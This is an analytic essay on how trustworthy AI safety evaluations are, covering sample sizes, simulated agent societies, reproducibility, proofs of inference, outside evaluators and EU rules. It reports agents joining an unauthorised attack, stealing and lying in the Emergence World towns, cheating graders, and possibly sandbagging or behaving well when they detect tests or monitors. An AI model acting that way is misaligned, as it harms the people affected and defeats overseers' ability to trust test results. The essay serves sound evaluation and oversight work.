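The true figures from July could be misread in the same way. About 700 of the 1,200 agents, or 58%, joined the attack on Hugging Face, but this doesn't mean that an agent working alone would have a 58% chance of attacking. The effective sample size for estimating that chance could be close to one. The incident is much better evidence that agents in a group can influence one another into an attack that their developer never authorised.

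Communication between agents can also make a count of bad behavior too low. If one agent warned the others that a monitor was watching, all of them might behave well, and the testers would record 1,200 clean runs.

### Ten agents in a town

In *Emergence World*, agents influence one another by design. The company Emergence AI built five copies of a simulated town and put ten agents in each. In four towns one model ran all ten agents, and the fifth had a mixture of models. The agents had jobs, lasting memories and more than 120 tools, and they died if they ran out of energy. The rules banned theft, violence and arson.

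| Model running the agents | Alive after 15 days | Recorded crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | About 180 or 204 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | Very few |
| Mixture of all four | 3 of 10 | Rose quickly, then levelled off |

The figure of 683 comes from Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction*. For the Grok town, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) reports 180 crimes, while ThePrint's *What happens in a world run by AI?* (2026) reports 204.

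A "crime" here is a successful use of one of three tools, which let an agent punch another agent, steal its credits or burn down a building. Failed attempts don't count, and neither do lies, bribes or threats, which *Emergence World* treats separately as "soft violations".

Crime totals are a poor way to rank the towns. Gemini's agents committed over three times as many crimes as Grok's, but they had 15 days, while all of Grok's agents were dead within four. Both towns averaged at least 45 crimes a day. Since Grok's agents were dying off during those four days, the rate per living agent was probably higher in their town. GPT-5-mini's low count doesn't show that its society was safe, because its agents barely cooperated and all died before the run ended.

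All 683 crimes happened among ten agents in one town, where a single theft could start a long feud, so they are not 683 independent pieces of evidence about Gemini 3 Flash. In an estimate of how often such a town turns violent, each complete run counts as one observation.

Emergence AI's researchers ran each configuration "several times" and show one representative run of each. They report that the exact numbers varied between runs but the general outcome for each configuration stayed the same. Several runs are much better evidence than one, but they support only loose claims about rates. If "several" meant five, and the Claude town was peaceful all five times, the 95% lower bound on how often it stays peaceful would be about 55%.

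The researchers argue that a high crime count under identical rules reflects the model's own tendencies and not the environment. The environment can't explain a difference that keeps recurring between otherwise identical towns, but a model's tendency to commit crimes may still depend on the conditions that all the towns shared. An agent that steals when energy is scarce might never steal when it is plentiful. The mixed town offers some evidence of this, since agents there behaved differently from agents with the same model in a town of their own. The researchers themselves conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it.

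These counts show that certain behavior is possible. For example, agents running on Gemini 3 Flash can go on burning buildings and stealing for two weeks in a simulated town after somebody has clearly told them not to. The counts don't support the headline that Claude was "the safest" as a general claim about models. The researchers say they did not design the study to rank models for real use, and the comparison puts one company's mid-sized model against smaller or faster models from the other companies.

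### Comparing a simulated society with a real one

Words such as "crime" and "governance" make it easy to read more into a simulated society than its records contain. *Agentic Large Language Models*, the textbook that recounts the Valentine's Day party, has a chapter called *Emergent Behavior in Multi-LLM Systems* (2026) that teaches students to question whether human concepts such as collective intelligence apply to groups of AI agents.

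*Emergence World* describes the Claude town's government as stable and deliberative. The town's agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. On the researchers' own scale, an approval rate above 85% suggests that voters are approving proposals as a formality. The researchers argue that the high turnout points to real engagement. It might, but agents that agree with whatever they read would also cast many votes and oppose almost nothing. To test which explanation is right, someone could submit a few harmful proposals and see whether the agents reject them.

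Researchers can check some concepts better in a simulation than in real life. When an agent told others that it had no credits left, the researchers could look up its balance. They used a language model to search for possible lies, then counted only the statements that the town's records showed to be false. This method establishes that an agent said something false, but it is harder to establish whether the agent meant to deceive anyone.

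None of these checks involves anything outside the simulation. Belinda Chiera of Adelaide University told Live Science that she sees *Emergence World* as a way to "stress-test a possibility space", not as a direct forecast of agents' behavior. In the same article, Adrian Kosowski, chief scientific officer of Pathway AI, warned against "overinterpreting single runs". He thinks long tests of agents become science only when researchers can reproduce, deliberately provoke and explain the sudden changes they observe.

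The platform makes part of this possible because researchers can switch off the live news and weather, repeat a run under the same conditions, and change one thing at a time. If doubling the energy supply ended the thefts in most repeats, they would learn something about the cause that no single 15-day run could show.

Forecasts would be a more demanding test. The researchers noticed that the five towns had already diverged within the first week, and they suggest that early signs might predict how a society turns out. It is easy to find early signs that match the outcomes of five finished towns. To test the idea, the researchers would have to write down a rule in advance and apply it to new towns.

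A rule that works on new simulated towns might not work outside simulations. Testing whether it applies to AI agents at work requires comparing its forecasts with records of real groups of agents. For the July incident, researchers could simulate a similar evaluation, forecast how many agents would join in once a few had started breaking the rules, and check the forecast against OpenAI's logs. Claims about human societies would need to be tested against data on real people, preferably data the models did not see in training, since a model might otherwise repeat a result it had read.

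## Checking that a computation did what its report says

A reader who doubts Emergence AI's account of what happened in one of its simulated towns can either run the simulation again for 15 days or trust the company. A mathematical certificate takes much less work to check. Anyone can confirm in a second that Heule and colleagues' split of the numbers up to 7,824 works, however long it took to find.

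Some evaluation results also come with something like a certificate. If a model breaks into a simulated network, the log lists its commands, and a checker can replay them on a fresh copy of the network without the model. As Kang and Kim point out, one working exploit is enough to show that a system is unsafe, so a successful replay confirms this however long the model took to find the attack.

Replaying only the successful attempts can't verify a success rate. Replaying the three attacks that Claude Mythos Preview completed would confirm that they work, but not that AISI made only ten attempts. To check the rate of 3 in 10, someone has to run the test again or trust the record of all ten attempts.

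### Three ways to repeat a result

Exact repetition means running the same program again on the same inputs with the same random numbers and checking that the output is identical. It exposes results that somebody altered, copied wrongly or produced with a different version of the model. Mistakes in the program go undetected, because the second run repeats them.

Statistical replication means making fresh runs under the same conditions and comparing the rates. It exposes luck and selective reporting. Suppose a developer reports no failures in 1,000 runs, and an outside team with the same software finds six in another 1,000. If the failure rate was the same in both tests, each failure was equally likely to occur in either, so the chance that all six would occur in the second is $1/2^6$, or about 1.6%. The outside team has good reason to ask what the developer did differently. If it had found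 only one failure, the chance would be 50%, which is no reason for suspicion.

In an independent reimplementation, a second team writes its own harness and grader from a description of the test. This exposes settings that the description leaves out and bugs in the original software. For example, a grader that checks only for the "flag" in a hacking task will credit cheating on every rerun, but a second team might write a grader that also checks how the agent got the flag.

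A mismatch between two implementations is harder to interpret than a failed exact repetition, because both implementations may be correct. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed widely between two harnesses, and neither score was a mistake. Two teams whose results agree may also share an error, because a bad description would lead both to build the same bad test.

### Why the same prompt gives different replies

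Most services that run language models can't repeat a run exactly, even with the temperature set to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a service chooses among the model's possible next tokens. At zero, the service always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt should get the same reply every time. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that when Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, tested this in 2025, 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different replies.

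The differences start with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and after adding the other 4 it rounds to 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

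Thinking Machines Lab found that the order changes mainly because the load on the server varies, as the software developer Simon Willison reported at the time (Willison (2025)). A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the programs that do the arithmetic divide up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that each of these programs can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but a user can't control which batch a request lands in. Many people had blamed parallel hardware, because thousands of small processors may finish in a different sequence each time, but the lab found that this is mostly not the cause.

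The rounding usually makes no visible difference. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the model continues from a different token. An agent may then open a different file at step 3 and be doing something else by step 300.

Thinking Machines Lab wrote arithmetic programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these programs, all 1,000 runs gave the same reply. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an overhead of about 61.5%, which the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, later reduced to about 34%.

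These figures understate the slowdown on a shared server. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request that needs repeatable output can force its whole batch through the slower programs, cutting throughput by 56% for every request in it. *LLM-42* lets the server work at full speed, checks the output afterwards, and redoes any part that differs, so the slowdown depends on how much of the traffic needs to be repeatable. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to fixed shapes, which gave 15% to 324% more throughput than Thinking Machines Lab's method. It works best when a server is busy and every request has to be repeatable. A large evaluation can easily meet both conditions, so evaluators could probably make their runs repeatable with less slowdown than the early figures suggest.

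Fixing the arithmetic isn't enough, because the software that schedules requests and stores earlier computations also determines what the arithmetic programs receive. *Vosti* (2026) argues that the guarantee has to cover the whole system. Hardware matters too. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* addressed the related problem of repeating a model's training on a different type of graphics processor (GPU). It repeated training exactly across three types, but the largest model had only 117 million parameters.

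Varied replies do little harm to a claim about a rate, since statistical replication doesn't need identical output. They matter more when somebody suspects that a developer invented or edited a transcript. If a server can give 80 different replies to one prompt without any tampering, a rerun that doesn't match the published transcript is very weak evidence of dishonesty.

### Reading the records

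A reviewer can often learn more from the logs of the original runs than from new runs, provided the logs contain everything that could have affected the result: the exact model version and settings, the full prompt, every tool call with its response, any chain of thought, and the grader's instructions and verdict. The logs also have to include runs that crashed or that somebody stopped. If a developer omits 10 such runs from a set of 20, a success rate of 3 in 20 is reported as 3 in 10.

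Nobody can read a million transcripts, so reviewers read a sample. If a tool was broken in 5% of the runs, a reviewer who reads 60 transcripts at random has about a 5% chance of missing every case ($0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$). If the fault affected one run in 1,000, the chance of seeing it in a sample that size is about 6%. Random reading is therefore good for finding common faults, but reviewers have to search for rare ones. For an existence claim, they should read every success, since there are usually few.

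Another model can do the searching, but people have to check its work, including the transcripts it cleared. Suppose a reviewing model flags 200 of 10,000 transcripts for cheating, and people confirm 150 of them. They then read 300 of the 9,800 cleared transcripts, chosen at random, and find three more cases of cheating. At that rate the model missed about 98 cases, so it caught 150 of roughly 248, or about 60%. This estimate is rough, because three cases in 300 are compatible with anything from about 20 to 280 missed cases. The share it caught could therefore be as low as 35% or as high as 88%. People should also judge the transcripts without knowing the model's verdict, or they may just go along with it.

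Examining an evaluation's failures can reveal errors that greatly change its score. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research from its code and data. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made the expected answer impossible to reproduce exactly. After corrections and a switch to a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. Some of the 53-point increase came from the new harness rather than the corrections. Rerunning the original test would not have revealed the problems, because the score would have been about 42% each time.

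The company that sold the model did this review. It had an obvious reason to look hard at failures, but would have had less reason to look for undeserved successes. Those successes can matter a great deal. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored its cheating.

Reviewers who rely on logs also have to trust whoever keeps them. Before the reviewers choose which transcripts to read, a developer can publish a hash of the log, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Reviewers can then detect later edits. But a matching hash only shows that the log hasn't changed since the hash was published, and the developer could have invented the whole log before then.

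### Having the hardware vouch for the run

One way to deal with an invented log is to run the test where neither side can interfere. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a program and encrypts its memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read or change it. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses one for safety tests, with a prototype that ran common benchmarks on Meta's Llama-3.1:

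1. The developer loads the model, and the auditor loads the test questions and the code that runs them. Neither sees the other's material.
2. The code runs the benchmark inside the protected environment.
3. The hardware signs a statement of what ran and what the result was, and the parties publish it in a public registry.

Running a computation in a protected environment has low overhead. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that protected environments on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, reduce throughput by 2.9% when 64 requests run at once and by 15.4% when only one does. However, everyone has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and trust that nobody has found a way to spy on the chip from outside.

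### Proving which model gave the reply

Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the chip maker. They rest on the fact that checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Language models spend most of their computation multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a server claims that $WX = Y$, where

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad X=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad Y=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

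The checker picks a random list of numbers, say $r = (1, 2)$, and compares $Yr$ with $W(Xr)$. Here $Xr = (17, 23)$, and both sides equal $(63, 143)$. If the server had claimed 23 instead of 22, $Yr$ would have started with 65, and the checker would have caught the error. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, computing the full product by the usual method takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million. A wrong answer can pass only if $r$ cancels the error, which is very unlikely when the numbers in $r$ are drawn from a large enough range.

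This check, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, requires the checker to have the weights. A modern proof system gets around that as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights. Like a hash, it is short, and nobody can later pass off other weights as the committed ones.
2. The model answers a request, and the prover (the program that writes the proof) commits to the intermediate values of the computation.
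3. A formula derives random challenges from those commitments, so the prover can't know the challenges while it is still choosing the values.
4. The prover answers the challenges, and the checker compares the answers with the commitments.

The proof is called zero-knowledge if the checker learns nothing about the weights except that the claim is true.

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that it built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a test on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. One H100 proved about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on a 24-thread processor. Per GPU, proving took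 about 72 times as long as running the same model in a standard engine, and 94 times as long at the heaviest load.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved that a 4,096-token run of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B was computed correctly, taking 92.5 seconds on a single GPU. The proof took 50 times as long as running the model on Solberg's own engine and about 90 times as long as running it on a faster standard engine. An older system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens of a 13-billion-parameter model. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, but part of that gain comes from a newer GPU, and zkLLM hides the model's weights while Sable doesn't. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so for now Sable suits only models whose weights are public.

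Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so proofs for a million replies of that length would cost about $64,000. A large company could easily afford that. Long agent runs are harder to prove. Sable ran out of GPU memory on a sequence of about 32,000 tokens, and AISI allowed Mythos Preview 100 million tokens per attempt.

The model in the proof also differs slightly from the one companies normally run. Proof systems need whole-number arithmetic with fixed rounding rules, so FlashProve and Sable both use an integer version of the model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most probable token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's integer model at every position. FlashProve's main benchmark also checked only one token per request,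 though checking every token of a reply took no measurable extra time.

A developer could avoid the mismatch by serving the integer version to users, which Solberg's engine makes practical with some loss of accuracy. Otherwise, a proven safety test applies to a model similar but not identical to the product. On two larger benchmarks, Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals, which suggests that the conversion largely preserves ordinary ability. But these scores are almost no evidence about whether a failure that occurs once in a million replies is equally rare in both versions.

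Users have to trust the checking software too, as with the Lean proofs. Anthropic doesn't promise that FlashProve's paper, its formal protocol and its running code all match.

### Checking only part of the work

Since full proofs take a lot of computation, several groups check a random part of the computation instead. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divided a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks. The prover commits to the values at every boundary between chunks before learning which chunks it has to prove. It always proves the first and last, which tie the computation to the prompt and the reply. In this test it also proved three random chunks, and the proof took 1,259 seconds in total.

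An auditor who checks three of 161 chunks at random has a 3/161 chance, or about 1.9%, of finding a single false chunk. The auditor would need 37 independent audits of the same fault for an even chance of finding it and 160 for a 95% chance. The method is better at catching a provider who cheats widely, for example by using a cheaper model throughout.

If the sample depends only on commitments the provider chose, the provider can keep making new commitments until the sample misses the false chunk. Lim and Yong found that each try took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2. To prevent this attack, the auditor has to record one set of commitments and only then supply a fresh random number.

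*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values, then reveals those along a path through the network. On Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds for a full proof. But the provider has to reveal the weights along the path and send a larger file, about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM.

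The system built by Song, an independent researcher, checks random blocks of the ordinary floating-point computation and allows for rounding errors, so it doesn't need an integer model. By default, it would accept a reply even if the provider had skipped just under half of the work. Lowering that limit to a tenth takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving work. The prototype can't yet produce full proofs for large models with hidden weights.

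Recomputing is the approach that needs the least computing power. *TOPLOC* stores a record of some of the model's internal values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A checker with the weights and the prompt runs the finished reply through the model in one pass and compares the values, allowing for small rounding differences. This is faster than the original run because the checker doesn't have to generate the tokens one at a time. In its tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

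| Method | Largest model in the examples above | Cost | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected hardware | Llama-3.1 | 2.9% to 15.4% of throughput | Trust in the chip maker |
| Full proof, FlashProve | 400 billion parameters | 72 to 94 times ordinary processing | The commitment and the proof |
| Full proof, Sable | 32 billion | Mostly 41 to 50 times Solberg's engine | The commitment and the proof |
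| Sampled proof, Lim and Yong | 70 billion | 1,259 seconds for 5 of 163 chunks | A random number chosen after the commitments |
| Recomputation, *TOPLOC* | 8 billion | Less than the original run | The weights and the prompt |

### A valid proof of a bad test

All these methods provide evidence that a particular model performed a particular computation, or most of it, but they don't show that the test was a good one. If an agent behaves well only because it recognises the simulated setting, a developer could prove that a million runs were computed correctly and still not know how the agent behaves in real use.

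A proof also can't reveal runs that nobody submitted. A developer could make five sets of test runs and publish proofs only for the set with the most favorable results. Registering each set before it starts would make this harder, unless the developer can run the same model elsewhere.

Proofs of inference leave a further gap when the model is an agent. They cover what the model wrote in response to its input, but not the software that produced the tool responses in that input. If somebody altered the simulated network to make an attack fail, every reply from the model would still have a valid proof. Protected hardware can close this gap if the simulated network also runs inside it.

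Lim and Yong point out that the commitment "binds particular weights, not a marketing name", so someone still has to confirm that the product named on the website uses those weights. Once that is confirmed, the proofs could be very useful to outside evaluators, who currently can't tell whether a company is serving the model they tested.

### Who is able to run a test again

Outsiders often lack something they need to rerun a computation. OpenAI's forecasts used private conversations, which it can't share, and public chats are only a partial substitute. When a company withdraws a model, outsiders can't repeat tests of it unless the weights are public. A newer version under the same name is a different model, so a different result from it isn't evidence against the original result.

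Many others can't afford to repeat an evaluation. One pass through *FrontierMath Erdős* or ARC-AGI-3 can cost about $20,000. A university group might afford that once, but not for each new model. Recomputing a random sample of existing runs would cost much less, but it requires the model's weights, which companies guard closely.

Rival developers have the money and skill to check each other's results, and a good reason to look for faults. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, Anthropic found concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially over misuse. But neither company audited the other's unpublished runs.

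### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The accord includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

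Anthropic has since named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the evaluators will have access similar to an employee's, so they can observe training and speak to staff. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. The choice of Accenture is awkward because the two companies already run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

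OpenAI arranged the six-week pilot with Transluce, but its relations with evaluators have also caused a dispute. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

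There are decent reasons to rely on developers' own runs. Developers have the weights, the full chains of thought and the real traffic, and without these nobody could have compared OpenAI's forecasts with what happened after release. They can do far more runs than anyone else. They also sometimes publish embarrassing findings, such as the errors that Williams and colleagues disclosed in their own forecasts.

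That last reason is weaker than it looks, because outsiders see only what a developer chose to disclose and can't tell how much of the bad news that includes. The developer also decides which tests to run, when to stop and which results to mention, and it has a product to sell. These choices can mislead readers even if the developer never lies. If staff investigate every surprising failure but accept every expected success without checking, as anyone might before a launch, the remaining errors will tend to make the model look better than it is.

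Outside evaluators bring specialised knowledge and think of tests that the developer didn't, as Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR. But they can't make up for weak methods, because an embedded evaluator who repeats an unrealistic test will get the same unrealistic result. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI systems, said in the same NPR report that it is very hard to use results to learn much about settings other than the one tested.

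Access to the weights and logs would, however, let an evaluator check with little computation whether the developer reported its runs honestly. Suppose a developer seals the logs of 10,000 runs and an embedded evaluator then recomputes 300 of them, chosen at random. If the developer had altered 100 of the logs, the evaluator would have a 95% chance of catching at least one, using about 3% of the original computation. This check would not uncover runs the developer never logged. Evaluators depend largely on employees to tell them about those, and Balesni says his former colleagues at OpenAI are now afraid to speak.

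## What a report must state, and the standards that ask for it

An auditor who confirms that a million runs took place and that nobody altered the logs still has to work out what those runs are evidence for. That depends on details a headline leaves out. Suppose a company sells an agent that handles files and email for small firms, and announces "no harmful action in one million simulated agent runs". The company, the agent and all the numbers that follow are invented.

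### A million clean runs, item by item

If we take this headline at face value, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 harmful runs in a million. A customer then asks for the details.

"Harmful action" here means that the agent deleted a file, or sent one outside the firm, without permission. Paying a false invoice or lying about unfinished work doesn't count. The headline also describes only what happened in the test, while customers want to know what will happen in their offices. The company therefore needs a rate claim: in office work for small firms, the agent deletes files or sends them outside the firm without permission on fewer than a stated number of tasks per million.

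The company ran each of 20,000 tasks 50 times. It drew 12,000 at random from requests customers had sent to its previous agent, and a language model wrote the other 8,000 from 40 templates. The written tasks can't help to estimate a rate, because nobody knows how often customers send anything like them, though they may be good for finding failures. Excluding them leaves 600,000 runs and a bound of 5 in a million on the rate.

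Those 600,000 runs cover only 12,000 tasks. The safest way to count is to treat each task as one unit, and to call it a failure if the agent does harm in any of its 50 runs. With no failures in 12,000 tasks, the bound is 250 in a million. (If most of the tasks came from a handful of customers, the number of independent units would be smaller still.)

Because of the model version and harness used, this result covers only the first 40 actions of a version of the model that is not on sale. The company tested the version of 3 March, then trained it further before putting it on sale. The harness stopped every run after 40 actions, while the product allows 400. In 18% of runs the agent was still working at that point, and the company counted those runs as harmless.

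The company had also dropped 300 randomly drawn tasks because the simulated office crashed. Staff now read the logs and find that server faults caused 299 of the crashes, but the agent caused the other by deleting a folder that the simulation needed to run. That failure makes the headline false, and one failure in 12,300 tasks gives a bound of about 390 in a million.

Another language model did the grading. To measure how many failures it missed, staff inserted unauthorised deletions and transfers into 200 transcripts, and the grader caught 160. If it also missed a fifth of the real ones, the bound rises to about 480 in a million. Real cases may be harder to spot than planted ones, so the company should describe how it made the planted ones. It should also say who decided that the grader had flagged 90 runs by mistake, because one wrong decision would add another failure to the count.

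| What the company discloses | Upper bound, per million |
|---|---|
| One million runs, no harmful action | 3 |
| 400,000 of the runs used tasks that no customer sent | 5 |
| The other 600,000 runs cover 12,000 tasks | 250 |
| One of 300 discarded tasks was a failure | 390 |
| The grader misses a fifth of harmful actions | 480 |

Some differences from real use have no number attached. The simulated firms never gave the agent administrator rights, but about a third of real customers do. A classifier labelled 30% of the simulated transcripts as tests, compared with 5% of real ones. The company can't convert either fact into a correction, so it has to state them next to the bound. An honest report would read roughly like this:

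> We ran the 3 March version of our agent on 12,300 tasks drawn at random from customers' requests to its predecessor, up to 50 times each, with a limit of 40 actions. On one task it deleted files without permission. Allowing for the grader's misses, we put the rate of unauthorised deletions and transfers below about 480 per million tasks in these conditions, with roughly 95% confidence. We did not test administrator rights, longer runs or the version now on sale. A classifier recognised 30% of our simulated transcripts as tests.

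If customers send the agent 100,000 tasks a day, the headline implies at most about one incident every three days, while the same results, reported accurately, are compatible with 48 a day. Both figures describe the same agent, which may be very safe. The company could get a much better bound from the same amount of computation by running 600,000 different tasks once each.

The one item still missing from the report is the result that would have made the company withdraw its claim. The company could have decided to withdraw it if more than three tasks failed. It could also have trained a copy of the agent to delete files and run the same test on it. If that copy had passed, a pass by the real agent would have been very weak evidence for the claim.

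### Deciding in advance

A company that picks its threshold after seeing the results can always pick one it has met. Preregistration means filing a dated plan before the results exist. The plan states the claim, the number of tasks and how the company will draw them, the grading instructions, the reasons for excluding a run, and when testing will stop.

Suppose the agent's true failure rate is one in 5,000 tasks. A test of 12,000 tasks will then show no failures about 9% of the time. If the company adjusts the test slightly and repeats it on new tasks until it has ten sets of results, the chance that at least one set shows no failures is about 61%. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because there is usually a plausible reason to think the previous version of a test was flawed.

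A registered plan can still be bad. If the company had registered the rule "Exclude all tasks on which the simulation crashes", which sounds sensible, the rule would still have hidden the deleted folder. Engineers also have to fix bugs they find halfway through. They can do that openly by recording the change and reporting the results under both the old rule and the new one.

Existence claims need preregistration much less, since one genuine instance settles them whatever the testers had planned.

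A forecast goes a step further than a plan, because the company commits itself to a statement about real use and then scores it. The choice of scoring rule matters. Suppose that the staff think there is a 20% chance that the agent will delete or send files without permission more than 50 times in its first 100,000 real tasks. A common rule, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the staff state 20%, their expected score is

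$$0.2 \times 0.8^2 + 0.8 \times 0.2^2 = 0.16.$$

If they play down the risk and state 1%, it is

$$0.2 \times 0.99^2 + 0.8 \times 0.01^2 \approx 0.196.$$

Over many forecasts, a company that understates what it believes will have a worse record than a candid one. Its staff can still be sincerely wrong, and those errors will also show up in the record.

A forecast can be scored only after customers have borne the risk. A company can reduce this risk by releasing the agent to a few hundred firms first and scoring the forecast there. It also needs to count the real failures with the same grader, as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.4, and to keep forecasts made before release separate from any it registers later. A record of scored forecasts cannot cover a disaster that has never happened.

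### Declaring the assumptions

Even a preregistered test depends on assumptions that cannot be checked by any run. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose in *Declare and Justify* that regulators who rely on AI evaluations require developers to publish and justify these assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit.

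They are mainly concerned with tests of dangerous capabilities, where a developer argues that a model is safe because it failed. For an existing model, that argument has three assumptions:

- The evaluators have thought of every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks can't do the dangerous thing that they stand for.
- The evaluators got the best performance out of the model that it is capable of.

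The middle assumption requires that success on the test be *necessary* for success at the real task. A model that fails every hacking puzzle might still get into a company's network by persuading the help desk to reset a password, in which case the puzzles were the wrong test.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, because evaluators can consult experts on what criminals do and can give themselves better access to the model than a criminal would. They currently see no way to justify the assumptions for a model that acts on its own, because it might find routes that no human would consider, or deliberately do badly on the test.

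Developers also use tests to predict whether the next model will be dangerous, and the paper lists seven assumptions behind this use. One is that warning signs appear early enough. Suppose a company tests its model each time it doubles the computation used for training, at 1, 2 and 4 units. If a warning sign appears at 2.1 units and a dangerous ability at 3, both will first show up in the test at 4. Another assumption is that the forecasts are accurate. Barnett and Thiergart wrote that evaluators had no track record to support this, and that there may not be many generations of models left in which to build one.

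Much more contentiously, they also suggest that regulators could forbid further development if a developer's justifications are missing or inadequate. Since they hold that nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions, a strict version of this rule would probably halt work on the most advanced models as soon as it took effect. Some people would welcome that, and others would reject the whole proposal because of it. But regulators could require developers to declare their assumptions without adopting this rule. A regulator could require the list, publish the reviewers' opinion of it and let someone else decide whether development should stop.

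Stating its assumptions would have improved the invented report and taken little effort. Most customers would immediately question the sentence "We assume that the agent behaves the same with administrator rights as without them."

### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires the companies behind the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which it describes as posing "systemic risk", to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to document adversarial tests. The Act doesn't explain how to do this well, but the safety chapter of the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) does.

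Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act applies to companies whether or not they sign. Its duties have applied since August 2025, and companies may show compliance in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's powers to enforce those duties began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission (2025) said it would focus on whether signatories keep to the code, so the code becomes the standard by which the regulator judges them. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

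Signatories promise that their evaluations will have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The code defines each term:

- **Internal validity** means that the result is accurate for the test setting. A grader that misses a fifth of the failures damages it.
- **External validity** means that the result can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. Leaving out administrator rights damages this.
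- **Reproducibility** means that other people can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

The code gives examples of how a company might demonstrate each one. For internal validity, they include large enough samples, statistical power, close inspection of transcripts, and repeated runs under varied conditions. For external validity, a company might document how the test environment differs from the real one. Because these are only examples, and the code sets no minimum number of independent tasks or maximum error rate for graders, two companies could comply with evidence of very different strength.

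The code is more specific about what a company must send to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the code, a company must submit a report on each model before it goes on the market. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to the risks, how the company ran and scored each evaluation, and how it elicited the model's abilities. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the company's argument for safety would no longer hold, which is close to stating what would count against the claim. The safety margin must account for how accurate similar assessments were in the past, which most companies could not show because they have not scored their earlier forecasts.

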